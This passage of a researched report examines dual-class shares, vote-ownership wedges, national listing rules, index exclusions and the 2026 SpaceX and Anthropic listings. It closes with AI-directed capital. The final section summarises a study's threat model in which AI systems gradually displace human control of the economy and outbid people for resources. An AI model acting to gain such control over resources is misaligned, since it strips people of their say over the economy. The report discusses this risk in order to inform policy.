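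The policy bars a listed company from disproportionately reducing the votes of its existing public shareholders. It is looser than Rule 19c-4 in some respects. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) explains that a company that already has high-vote shares may generally issue more of them. Foreign companies need only follow their home country's law.

The timing therefore matters more than the size of the gap. A founder complies with the policy if she creates shares with ten or even fifty votes each for herself the day before her company goes public. She breaks it if she does so the day after. The policy protects people who bought shares expecting equal votes, but it doesn't limit the gap between control and ownership at a new company.

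### Germany, Hong Kong and Britain

Germany had allowed some companies to issue multiple-vote shares for most of a century. A 1998 reform of company law banned new ones, and existing ones later lapsed unless shareholders had voted to keep them. Companies could still issue non-voting preference shares for up to half of their capital. In a company that issued the maximum, a family with half the voting shares had half the votes but only a quarter of the capital, a gap of 25 percentage points.

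In December 2023 Germany allowed multiple-vote shares again. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the aim was to stop start-ups from choosing a foreign legal form just to get unequal votes. Each share can carry at most ten times the ordinary vote. Every affected shareholder must agree, a requirement the law firm SZA (2023) noted in the government's draft. In practice, founders therefore have to act early, while the company has few shareholders.

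According to Norton Rose Fulbright, once the company is listed, the extra votes lapse when the holder transfers the shares or ten years after the listing, whichever comes first. Shareholders can extend the ten-year limit by up to ten years. The conservative opposition tried to loosen the time limit and to replace the unanimity requirement with the majority needed to change a company's charter, but SZA (2023) reported in December that the amendment had failed.

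The time limit makes the German rule considerably stricter than the American one. When the extra votes lapse, a founder with 20% of the shares goes from 71.4% of the votes to 20%, even without a takeover bid.

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, wanted to list in Hong Kong but went to New York in 2014, after Hong Kong's stock exchange would not accept a structure that let Alibaba's partners nominate most of the board. In April 2018, the exchange changed its rules to admit large, innovative companies with shares carrying up to ten votes each. The holders of these shares had to be directors and together own at least 10% of the company when it listed. They lost the extra votes if they left the board or transferred the shares, but there was no fixed time limit on those votes. Some decisions, including changes to the charter and the choice of independent directors, still required one vote per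 share.

Until the end of 2021, Britain kept companies with unequal votes out of its premium listing category, which most large companies used. It then allowed unequal votes for up to five years at a ratio of at most twenty to one, and holders could use the extra votes only for narrow purposes such as keeping the founder on the board. In July 2024 the regulator replaced these rules with ones that set no cap on the ratio and no time limit for founders and other individuals, though extra votes held by institutional investors expire after ten years. High-vote shares still generally lose their extra votes when transferred, and a company must create them before it lists.

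### The EU's 2024 directive

The European Union went further and ordered countries that still had bans to allow unequal votes in some companies. *Directive (EU) 2024/2810* (2024) covers companies joining multilateral trading facilities, which are markets with lighter rules than the main exchanges and mostly serve smaller companies. Member states must let a company with no shares on any public market adopt multiple-vote shares to join one of these facilities, and the facility cannot refuse it for having them. Member states may still ban such shares on the main exchanges.

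Shareholders must approve the structure by at least a qualified majority, a threshold above half that national law sets. If the company already has several classes of shares, each class that would lose rights votes separately. The company must disclose how many votes each class has and, if it knows, who holds more than 5% of the votes through high-vote shares. Markets must label the shares so that buyers can recognise them.

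The directive requires each state to choose at least one of two further limits. One is a cap on the ratio between the highest and lowest votes per share, which each state sets for itself. A cap of twenty to one lets a founder keep half the votes with 4.8% of the equity, compared with 9.1% at ten to one.

The alternative is to require a second majority for important decisions. If a change to the charter needs two-thirds of the votes, the founder with 20% of the shares and 71.4% of the votes could pass it alone. Under this option, she would also need two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, or of the votes within each class the change would harm, so she would have to win over other shareholders. But the second requirement does not apply to appointing or dismissing directors, so she would still control the board.

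States can make extra votes expire on a set date or when the holder sells, dies or retires. These limits are optional, so a state could comply while letting founders keep their extra votes indefinitely.

Member states had until December 5, 2026 to change their laws, and it is too early to say how many met the deadline. Finland already allowed multiple-vote shares on its market for smaller companies, so the law firm Hannes Snellman expected a minimal version of the directive to change little there. Spain needed a bigger change because its company law ties a share's votes to its nominal value. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2024) expected the directive to bring multiple-vote shares into Spanish law for the first time.

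Germany had changed its law before the directive existed, and *Mehrstimmenrechte nach dem EU Listing Act* (Irmscher, 2025) examines whether that law needs further reform. Its unanimity rule may conflict with the directive. The directive requires "at least" a qualified majority, which arguably permits unanimity, but a right that any single shareholder can block is of little use. Member states must tell the European Commission by December 2027 how many companies have listed with multiple-vote shares, and a year later the Commission must report on whether to extend the directive to other markets.

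### Did the bans narrow the gap?

The American evidence suggests that the NYSE prevented many gaps between control and ownership from forming. Dual-class shares were rare while the exchange enforced its rule against them and spread in the 1980s as the rule weakened. But a wave of hostile takeovers came at the same time, so some of that spread might have happened anyway. Laws that had made pyramids expensive since the 1940s also helped, because they left founders who could not issue ten-vote shares without a cheap substitute.

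In Israel, companies going public in Tel Aviv from 1990 could issue only shares with one vote each. Companies already listed with two share classes could keep them, but to raise more money on the exchange they had to merge the classes first or sell only high-vote shares. By 2000 more than 80 of the 109 dual-class companies had merged their shares, and by early 2009 only seven still had two classes.

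In *Long Term Changes in Voting Power and Control Structure*, Lauterbach and Yafeh (2009) followed 80 of the companies that merged their share classes, from two years before the change to seven years after, and compared them with 25 companies that kept both classes until at least 2000. The Journal of Corporate Finance later published the study (Lauterbach and Yafeh, 2011), but the figures here come from the working paper.

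| Controllers' average share of the votes | Two years before | One year before | Year of merger | Three years after | Seven years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that merged their classes | 67.2% | 69.3% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Comparison companies, same calendar years | 65.3% | 65.0% | 64.9% | 66.3% | 73.5% |

Controllers prepared for the merger by buying shares in the year before it, mostly low-vote shares that were about to gain votes. This raised their share of the equity by about four percentage points. Many bought again afterwards. Controllers whose companies sold new shares after the merger saw their share of the votes fall from 67.4% to 57.7% within about three years, then steadily bought more shares to raise it again.

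Seven years after the merger, controllers had more votes on average than they had started with. But controllers of the comparison companies had been buying shares too, probably because prices were low in the late 1990s. Relative to them, controllers who merged their share classes lost about five percentage points of the votes. Almost all of that loss came from companies that merged in 1993 or later, while controllers who had merged earlier recovered nearly all the votes they had lost.

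Lauterbach and Yafeh report that the gap between votes and ownership almost vanished. It closed largely because controllers bought more of their companies, which gave them a stronger interest in running them well. But the gap had been small to begin with. The average controller lost only 3.6 percentage points of the votes in the year the share classes were merged, while American founders with ten-vote shares can have gaps above 40 points. Nobody knows whether an American founder with 10% of the equity could afford to buy more shares as the Israeli controllers did.

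The ban made little difference to who was in charge. Control changed hands about as often in both sets of companies, and neither profits nor share values improved by a statistically significant amount.

Few of these controllers turned to pyramids either. Only two of the 80 companies clearly belonged to a business group in 1995, compared with about a quarter of all listed companies. The official committee that later described Israel's pyramids as a way around the one-vote rule could still be right, because the study covers only companies that already had two share classes. A family that listed its first company after 1990 never had that option, so a pyramid was the main device left to it.

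The largest shareholders of European companies had more to lose when their companies merged share classes. Lauterbach and Yafeh cite a study of 71 such companies by the economist Anete Pajuste, in which the largest shareholder's votes fell from an average of 38.7% to 22.8%, while the equity stake fell from 25% to 22.8%. The gap of nearly 14 points between votes and equity disappeared, this time mainly because the largest shareholder gave up votes. These shareholders started with less than a majority on average, so some may have given up real power.

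### Competition for listings, or a change of mind?

Competition explains the timing of the withdrawals well. The NYSE said it still believed in its policy but gave it up once companies could get much the same benefits from Nasdaq. Hong Kong changed its rules after losing Alibaba, and Germany acted to keep its start-ups from incorporating abroad. The EU complains in the directive that companies in countries with bans have to move elsewhere, sometimes outside the Union, if they want unequal votes. Britain, perhaps the most telling case, imposed fairly strict safeguards in 2021 and abandoned several of them less than three years later, too soon to have learned much about how they worked.

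Defenders of unequal votes would say that regulators withdrew the bans because they came to see the advantages of such votes. The EU argues that fear of losing control keeps founders from listing, especially those with long projects that need a lot of money early on. If a ban keeps such a company private, the public can't invest in it. Investors who buy at the listing know that the votes are unequal, and if they expect the founder to abuse her position they will pay less for the shares, so she bears the cost.

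The evidence on dual-class shares is mixed. Most of the American studies that Lauterbach and Yafeh review are negative about them, including one that found dual-class companies make more bad acquisitions. But another found faster growth and higher returns at companies that introduced a second class. Two surveys of the field, one by Burkart and Lee, conclude that the case for imposing one share, one vote is weak. The SEC had reached a similar view of the evidence in 1988, when competition between exchanges was already intense, so its doubts about a strict ban were not simply an excuse invented later.

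The argument about price is reasonable but incomplete. A buyer at the listing can discount the shares for the founder's incentives on that day, but predicting how far the founder's stake will shrink over the next twenty years is much harder. Expiry dates for the extra votes address that problem directly, but competition has weakened them more than any other safeguard. American exchanges never required them, Britain dropped its limit for founders, and the EU made them optional. The discount also does nothing for people who never buy the shares but worry about how much of the economy a few founders control.

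Some large investors had meanwhile stopped waiting for the exchanges. They asked the firms that compile stock indexes to leave dual-class companies out.

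## Did excluding dual-class companies from stock indexes change anything?

The index rules of 2017 kept some companies out of some funds, but they had little visible effect on how companies divide their votes. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with more than one class of shares from joining its main American indexes, then dropped the rule in 2023. FTSE Russell still requires public shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes, but most founders with ten-vote shares can easily meet that test. Dual-class listings became more common while both rules applied. In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic both went public with unequal votes in very large share sales.

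### Why an index can discipline a company

An index gives each of its companies a weight, usually based on the market value of its free float, the shares that outsiders can trade. An index fund buys shares in all of them in proportion to their weights, whatever the price. If the index firm removes a company, the funds that copy the index sell its shares, and if it refuses to add a company, they don't buy. With fewer buyers, the shares should fetch a lower price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

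*Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion* (Hirst and Kastiel, 2019) explains that investors who objected to shares with unequal votes turned to index providers because regulators and stock exchanges allowed companies to go public with such shares.

Exclusion from an index can reduce demand for a company's shares by less than the size of index funds suggests. FTSE Russell's *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026) put the assets measured against its US indexes at $11.6 trillion, including $2.7 trillion in funds that copy them. It also considered a possible $30 billion share sale by SpaceX. Funds copying its large-company indexes held $2.3 trillion, and SpaceX would have a weight of about 0.05%, so they would buy $1.15 billion of shares. SpaceX would have lost those purchases, or 3.83% of the sale, if it had been excluded from these indexes.

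Exclusion from the S&P 500 would cost more, because more money follows S&P's indexes than any other firm's. The loss also grows as insiders sell shares and the free float expands. But a founder bears only part of the loss. If exclusion lowered the share price of a $10 billion company by 2%, a founder with a tenth of the equity would lose $20 million on paper, which she may well think control is worth, and the other owners would lose $180 million.

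### Snap's non-voting shares

When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public in March 2017, it became the first company to offer the public only non-voting shares, according to *Snap decision* (2017), a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk. A founder with ten-vote shares loses her majority if she sells enough of her equity, but a founder who keeps every vote can sell almost all of it and stay in control. If she owns a tenth of the equity, the gap between her share of the votes and her share of the equity is 90 percentage points.

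The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, complained to the index firms. Its deputy director, Amy Borrus, told Fortune (2017) that the council wanted them to at least exclude new companies whose shares carried no votes.

Investors who dislike shares with few or no votes can pay less for them or avoid them, but an index fund has to buy the shares in its index at whatever price other investors have set. As more savings move into index funds, fewer investors can punish a company for taking away their votes.

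### What the index firms decided

In April 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices asked for views on companies with several share classes. More than 80% of respondents wanted some restriction, according to the firm's 2022 consultation paper, and many thought voting rights were part of what defines a common share. On July 31, the firm stopped adding such companies to the S&P Composite 1500, which combines the S&P 500 with the firm's indexes of medium-sized and small companies.

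S&P Dow Jones Indices did not apply the exclusion to its broadest indexes. It explained that those indexes cover everything an investor can buy, while the S&P Composite 1500 already had stricter entry rules, including positive earnings (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2017).

Existing members, including Alphabet and Facebook, kept their places permanently. JD Supra's *S&P Announces Methodology Change* (2017) names Snap and the meal-kit company Blue Apron among those shut out. The Society for Corporate Governance's *S&P Dow Jones, FTSE Russell Indices Restrict Multi-Class Share Listings* (2017) notes that a company spun off from an existing member could also join. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2017), a member that reorganised into several share classes could stay if S&P's index committee agreed.

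A company failed S&P's test if its balance sheet showed more than one class of common stock, even if every share carried the same vote. "Up-C" companies failed for this reason, because they use a second class so that the owners of a private business can take it public with less tax. The rule did not prevent a family from controlling a member of the S&P 500 through a pyramid of companies with one share class each.

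FTSE Russell, which belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group, instead required companies from developed markets to have more than 5% of their votes in the hands of free-float shareholders (FTSE Russell 2017). The rule applied to newcomers from autumn 2017, while existing members had until September 2022 to change their share structures.

Of the investors and others who replied to FTSE Russell, 68% wanted a minimum. Of those, 55% preferred 25% of the votes and 23% preferred 5%. FTSE Russell chose 5% because it thought 25% would disrupt its global indexes too much. It also noted that most supporters of 25% used its British indexes, where a company already needed a free float of at least 25%.

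Even the higher figure of 25% would not have affected the best-known dual-class companies. *How Index Changes May Affect Investors* (2017), by the investment consultancy Callan, listed Square, Workday, Viacom and CBS as companies that a 25% test would affect, but not Facebook or Google. FTSE Russell's analysis found 37 companies below 5%. Callan said the rule would keep out Snap and might also affect VMware, Hyatt Hotels and Dell.

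MSCI, whose indexes many international funds track, considered the strictest measures but adopted none of them for its main indexes. In June 2017 it proposed to drop non-voting shares if the shares in public hands carried less than 25% of a company's votes. That November it temporarily stopped adding companies with unequal voting rights to several broad indexes while it studied the subject more widely. MSCI (2018) confirmed the pause in January 2018.

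Its next proposal addressed the gap between control and ownership more directly. MSCI (2018) suggested keeping all these companies but reducing their weights based on the share of votes held by public shareholders, with a three-year grace period for existing members. In a simple version, a company whose public shareholders have 47.4% of the votes would count at 47.4% of its usual weight, and index funds would buy less than half as many of its shares. Every extra vote a founder held would then lower the company's weight, whereas a pass-or-fail test has no effect until she crosses the threshold. FTSE Russell had seen "strong theoretical appeal" in this approach but thought it too complicated.

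MSCI dropped the idea in October 2018 and kept its main indexes unchanged. MSCI (2018) reported overwhelming support for one share, one vote but deep division over whether an index should enforce it. It promised a separate index series that took voting rights into account, for funds that wanted one. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager and a major MSCI client, had argued that securities regulators should set voting standards, according to Business Recorder's *MSCI indexes will not restrict stocks that deny shareholders a vote* (2018). The British fund manager LGIM (2018) called the decision a U-turn and complained that Snap could now return to MSCI's indexes.

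An optional index that excludes dual-class companies puts little pressure on them, because only the funds that choose to follow it stop buying their shares.

### What the 5% test catches

FTSE Russell divides the votes held by free-float shareholders by all the votes in the company, including those on unlisted shares. FTSE Russell's *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) gives an example of a company that fails the hurdle. The company has 100 million listed shares with one vote each, 65% of them in the free float, and 300 million unlisted shares with ten votes each. Free-float shareholders hold 65 million of the 3.1 billion votes, or 2.1%.

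If one family owns everything outside the free float, it has 97.9% of the votes and 83.75% of the equity, a wedge of only about 14 points. A founder who holds a tenth of the equity in ten-vote shares has a wedge three times as wide, yet her company easily passes the index rule.

| Controller's equity | Votes per controller's share (public shares have one, except in the last row) | Public's votes | Wedge (points) | Passes the 5% test? |
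|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 47.4% | 42.6 | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | 8.3% | 81.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 200 | 4.3% | 85.7 | No |
| 70% | 10 | 4.1% | 25.9 | No |
| 10% | 1 (public shares have none) | 0% | 90 | No |

If the controller's shares carry ten votes each, a company fails the test only when the controller owns about two-thirds of the equity or more. A founder with a tenth of the equity could give each of her shares 170 votes, and the company would still pass. The test also misses pyramids. If a parent owns 51% of a company's ordinary shares, the public can hold the other 49% of the votes, however little of the parent is owned by the family that controls it.

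A company with one vote per share has no gap between control and ownership, but it can still fail FTSE Russell's voting-rights test if its owner has sold less than 5% of its shares to the public. It would also fail the separate minimum for free float.

The test does cover shares with no votes or almost none, the problem Snap had raised. FTSE Russell excluded every share class of any company that failed the test, because it feared that companies would otherwise replace non-voting shares with shares carrying a token vote. It described the rule as a line in the sand and promised to review the 5% figure every year, but it has not raised the figure since.

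### S&P changes its mind

In October 2022 S&P Dow Jones Indices asked market participants whether it should keep its ban on dual-class companies. Since 2017 more companies had gone public with unequal voting rights, especially in technology, and more of them had adopted sunset clauses, which end the extra votes after a set time. The consultation form (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2022) listed six options, from tightening the ban to abolishing it. One would have admitted companies whose extra votes expired within seven years of listing, and another would have admitted Up-C companies and others whose share classes had equal votes.

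S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) ended its exclusion of companies with several share classes on April 17, 2023. These companies could then join the S&P Composite 1500 if they met the other requirements. Up-C companies also became eligible, according to Davis Polk's *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* (2023).

S&P gave two reasons for admitting dual-class companies, according to *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes* in the investment magazine CIO. So many technology companies now had several share classes that excluding them no longer served the indexes' purpose. The exemption for existing members was also inconsistent, since Alphabet, Meta, Berkshire Hathaway and the New York Times could stay while similar newcomers could not join.

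S&P had created a real inconsistency, but it could have ended it without dropping the exclusion. It could have put a time limit on its exemption, as FTSE Russell had, though index funds would then have had to sell Alphabet and Meta unless those companies eliminated their extra-vote shares. It could also have admitted companies with a seven-year sunset clause, which would have given founders a reason to adopt one.

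The first reason is more persuasive if an index is meant to describe the market, but it awkwardly implies that the case for lifting the ban grew stronger as more companies defied it.

The Council of Institutional Investors wrote that it was "disappointed both by the decision and the opaque process", according to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. S&P replied that it had consulted the market. It did not give the number of respondents who favoured each option in its announcement, although it had offered on the consultation form to release replies on request.

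The first large company that analysts expected to benefit was Blackstone, an investment firm worth about $100 billion. Its chief executive, Steve Schwarzman, controlled a partnership whose preferred stock effectively carried 39.7% of the votes. This was not strictly a dual-class structure, and S&P's rule counted only common stock, so Blackstone's eligibility had been in doubt.

### New listings before, during and after the ban

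If the ban discouraged unequal voting rights, fewer new companies should have adopted them while it applied. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts the dual-class companies among each year's American listings. The table combines his yearly counts from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026), leaving out 2017 and 2023 because S&P changed its rule partway through each.

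| Years | S&P's ban | All new listings with dual-class shares | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Not yet adopted | 14.6% (95 of 650) | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| 2018–2022 | In force | 25.9% (197 of 761) | 42.2% | 18.0% |
| 2024–2025 | Withdrawn | 32.7% (53 of 162) | 46.7% | 27.4% |

Dual-class shares became more common under the ban, in technology and elsewhere. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026) finds that the share of new American listings with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Other counts give different percentages but also show a rise.

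The ban may still have held some founders back, because nobody knows how fast the share would have risen without it. In technology, the rise began before the ban, with the proportion of new listings that had two share classes jumping from 5.7% in 2014 to 36.8% in 2015. It reached 43.3% in 2017, then fell to about 35% in the next two years. The fall may be a response to the ban, but it amounts to about three companies a year, since there were fewer than 40 technology listings annually.

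Market conditions probably mattered more than index exclusion. Founders can demand more when investors are eager to buy, and Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new listings, says dual-class shares are easier to sell in a boom. By its count, dual-class companies made up 32% of listings in the boom of 2021 and only 14% in 2022, although S&P's ban applied in both years.

The end of the ban had no immediate effect either. By Ritter's count, the proportion was 22.2% in 2024, about the same as in 2019. It then jumped to 41.1% in 2025. Companies settle their share structures well before they list, so the jump may be a delayed effect of ending the ban, but a stronger market could equally explain it.

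The founders most likely to want extra votes also had little reason to worry about S&P's exclusion of dual-class companies, because a young company needed profits and some time on the market before it could join the S&P 1500. David Blitzer, who chaired the committee overseeing S&P's indexes, said in 2017 that S&P would not add a stock like Snap for six to twelve months anyway. A company that was losing money might have waited years even without the exclusion.

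The ban changed which companies belonged to the index. *Dual/Multi-Class Structure Trends* (Morrison 2023) summarises data from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting. Between 2015 and 2022, the proportion of companies with unequal votes stayed flat in each of the three indexes that make up the S&P 1500, but rose in the rest of the Russell 3000, a broader index, mainly because of new listings. This pattern fits a rule that kept new dual-class companies out of S&P's indexes without leading them to adopt equal votes.

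Sunset clauses, which end a company's extra votes later, also became more common, particularly outside the S&P 1500. They can eventually close the gap between control and ownership, but S&P's rule is unlikely to have caused the increase, since it treated companies the same with or without a sunset clause. A more plausible cause is pressure from the same investors who had lobbied the index firms.

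There is little evidence that companies changed their charters to satisfy FTSE Russell. In February 2026 it was considering waiving the 5% test for very large companies whose public shares carried at least some votes. It said that its US indexes did not then exclude any company that the waiver would help. Either every such company had adapted or the test had rarely affected them, and the arithmetic makes the second explanation much more likely.

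### Does exclusion hurt the people it is meant to protect?

People buy index funds to own the whole market cheaply. Callan pointed out in 2017 that Alphabet was the second-largest company in the Russell 3000, so a fund that left it out would no longer own the whole market. Professional stock pickers could then beat the index by buying the successful companies it had excluded.

The returns on dual-class companies partly support this argument. Ritter compared new listings from 1980 to 2024 with established companies of similar size and valuation over the three years after their first day of trading. Technology companies with dual-class shares beat their matches by 18.6 percentage points on average, while those with a single class trailed theirs by 2.4. In other industries, dual-class companies trailed by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

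These averages don't show that unequal voting rights made the technology companies more successful. Investors may accept unequal voting rights only from founders whose companies look exceptional, and a few huge successes among 309 companies can raise the average substantially. Three years is also too short to show what happens as a founder sells her equity over decades.

*Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It examines how the whole stock market responded in the 1980s when the exchanges and the SEC changed their rules to make unequal votes easier or harder to adopt. Share prices rose on news of tighter rules and fell on news of looser ones, so investors seem to have disliked unequal votes on balance. The reaction varied between companies, which suggests that investors favoured unequal votes at well-governed companies and those that did a lot of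 research. In the long run, however, the study finds that bans lowered research output, company value and profits.

That study tested bans on listing, which are much harsher than exclusion from an index, and many other events were moving the market on the same days. Its long-run results also conflict with studies that link wide gaps between control and ownership to lower company value. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* concludes that research on the value of dual-class shares remains inconclusive, partly because it has focused on founders protecting their positions and neglected what their vision might contribute to the company.

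Supporters of exclusion worry about the incentives of future founders, even if they accept that many dual-class companies have done well. Some respondents to FTSE Russell's 2017 consultation argued that without a minimum share of votes for public shareholders, future technology companies would have little reason to offer the public any. If the threat of exclusion persuades founders to give up some votes, their companies join the index and investors lose nothing. Investors lose out only when founders refuse and their companies are excluded, as often happened under S&P's ban.

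The exclusions probably cost index investors little. S&P permanently exempted the large companies Callan had in mind, and FTSE Russell exempted them for five years. Neither Alphabet nor Facebook came close to failing the 5% test anyway. Index investors missed only newcomers, most of which were small compared with the market.

### SpaceX and the rules in 2026

The exemption for existing members would not cover the companies that index firms expected to list in 2026. In its February consultation, FTSE Russell named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposed adding very large companies to its US indexes after five days of trading, instead of at the next quarterly review, and waiving the 5% minimums for free float and votes.

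FTSE Russell adopted fast entry in May but kept the minimums. Too few respondents supported a waiver, and some saw the voting rule as an attraction of the Russell indexes, according to its *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). Instead, FTSE Russell gave large newcomers a grace period. They can enter with less than 5% of their votes in public hands if lock-ups, the agreements that stop insiders from selling straight after a listing, will expire within twelve months and bring the public's share above 5%.

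SpaceX, the rocket company that had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began trading on June 12. It raised about $75 billion at a valuation near $1.77 trillion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). The sale covered about 4% of the company. Public shares have one vote each and insiders' shares have ten, so the buyers received less than 4% of the votes. SpaceX therefore relied on the grace period. FTSE Russell expected SpaceX to qualify and planned to add it at the June review.

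Two days before the listing, public pension officials from New York, Illinois and Maryland, whose funds manage more than $600 billion, had asked for a pause. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026) warned of a race to the bottom among index firms. Nasdaq had already loosened the entry standards for its Nasdaq-100, and CRSP had introduced a new route into its indexes for giant listings. The officials also asked what FTSE Russell would do if a company was still below 5% after twelve months, and argued that the condition might mean little without a removal date.

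According to the letter, Musk would have about 80% of the votes after the listing. Since high-vote shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, he would need at least 28.6% of the equity to have that many votes, so the wedge between his votes and his equity would be at most 51.4 percentage points. The other shareholders would have about 20% of the votes, and SpaceX would pass the 5% test if at least a quarter of those were in the free float.

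Musk is even harder to remove than his share of the votes suggests. Only a majority of the ten-vote shares can oust him as chief executive and chairman, and he controls about 85% of the votes in that class. No index firm considers this kind of provision in its voting test.

S&P took a stricter line on giant listings, but not because of their voting rights. On June 4 it refused to relax its requirements for profits, free float and time on the market. SpaceX could not join the S&P 500 quickly because it had lost $4.9 billion in 2025. It now has to meet only the ordinary requirements, whereas the 2017 rule would have excluded it for as long as it had two share classes, however profitable it became.

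### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Some of its suppliers bought shares alongside the public.

The public's Class A shares have one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has the other 50.1%. Lichtenberg explains that this share has no claim on profits and that new share issues cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

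Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. If only the Class F share is counted, their wedge as a group is about 40 points. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and widen the wedge to 48 points.

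The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses most of the directors. It holds the only Class T share, which has no claim on profits and never expires. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who advises the government on national security. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but normally no vote.

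The wedge is a poor measure of whether the trust is good for shareholders. Trustees who own nothing have no other companies in the group to favour at shareholders' expense, but they also have no financial reason to protect shareholders' returns, and shareholders cannot replace them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust will be the stronger power. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic while enough of them remain, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

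Anthropic has five classes of common stock, so S&P's old ban would have kept it out of the S&P 500. Its accounts are now the bigger obstacle, because S&P requires profits under standard accounting rules and Anthropic's filing showed a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the rising value of convertible notes and adds that the business itself generated cash.

Anthropic can easily pass FTSE Russell's test, which requires free-float shareholders to hold more than 5% of the votes. Class A has 49.9% of the votes on most matters, so those shareholders need to own only slightly more than a tenth of that class, and the grace period allows a year for lock-ups to expire. Yet Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. A company can therefore have nearly ten times the public votes that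 the index requires and still give its public shareholders almost no influence over the results.

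## Could the same levers cap capital that AI systems direct?

Most of the older rules targeted ownership by making controllers sell companies, buy more shares or give up extra votes. An AI system can direct assets without owning any, so most of these rules would not affect it or would affect only the people who use it. Rules imposed on the brokers, payment companies and others that an AI system needs in order to trade look more promising. Nobody seems to have proposed adapting the rules on pyramids, loops or unequal votes to AI systems, so any account of how they would work is inference.

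### How much capital AI systems direct today

AI-directed capital means assets whose use an AI system decides, whoever legally owns them. The largest known examples are investment funds. In July 2024, after a trial with about $100 million, the hedge fund firm Bridgewater launched a $2 billion fund that relied mainly on machine learning for its returns (Fortune, 2024). The strategy had reportedly passed $5 billion by March 2026 (*Bridgewater*, HedgeCo.Net). Another AI-based hedge fund, Numerai, grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year (*Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, Hedgeweek).

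People still make some of the decisions in such funds. Hedgeweek reported that Bridgewater's fund, at its launch, left managing risk, acquiring data and executing trades to humans. At Poesis, a new Californian asset manager, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers) do research and propose trades, but the investment team approves each one, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). If the team accepts nearly every proposal, the AI system is effectively choosing the investments. Outsiders can't tell how often the team rejects one.

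Funds like these were rare in Europe a few years ago. In early 2024, 106 funds told investors they used AI, according to the EU securities regulator ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). Together they held just over €13 billion. AI was the main driver of decisions in about 30% of them, and that group held only 5% of the money, or roughly €650 million. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but a survey of financial firms in the third quarter of 2025 still found little autonomy. In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), firms described 836 uses of AI, of which 17% involved agents and 5% ran with the human "out of the loop". Only ten were for algorithmic trading.

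Software agents also spend money directly. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. But the number of payments is a poor guide to how much money agents direct. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of TRM Labs examined x402, a system that lets a program pay for data or a service when it requests them. TRM found 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. About half the money remained after TRM removed payments that addresses had made to themselves and other suspicious flows. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that half, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts.

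### Why anyone would want a cap

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to seize it. Today's economy mostly serves people because it needs their work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems replace workers, money will stop flowing mainly to people, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

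Competition would also push companies to let AI systems choose investments and suppliers, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but lose their say over where resources go, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The fear in this case is that no person would control the economy, whereas Roosevelt feared that a few people would control too much of it.

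Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets or participation in markets, and taxing AI-generated revenue, but they don't propose a numerical limit. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The sums AI systems direct today are also far too small to show that the process has begun, so the case for a cap depends on where competition is likely to lead.

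### Why the wedge is the wrong measure

Suppose an owner lets an AI system manage a portfolio and vote its shares. The system has all the control rights in the portfolio and none of the cash-flow rights, so the wedge between them is 100 percentage points. If the portfolio includes 30% of a company, the system's wedge in that company is 30 points. The wedge always equals the system's control, so measuring both adds no information.

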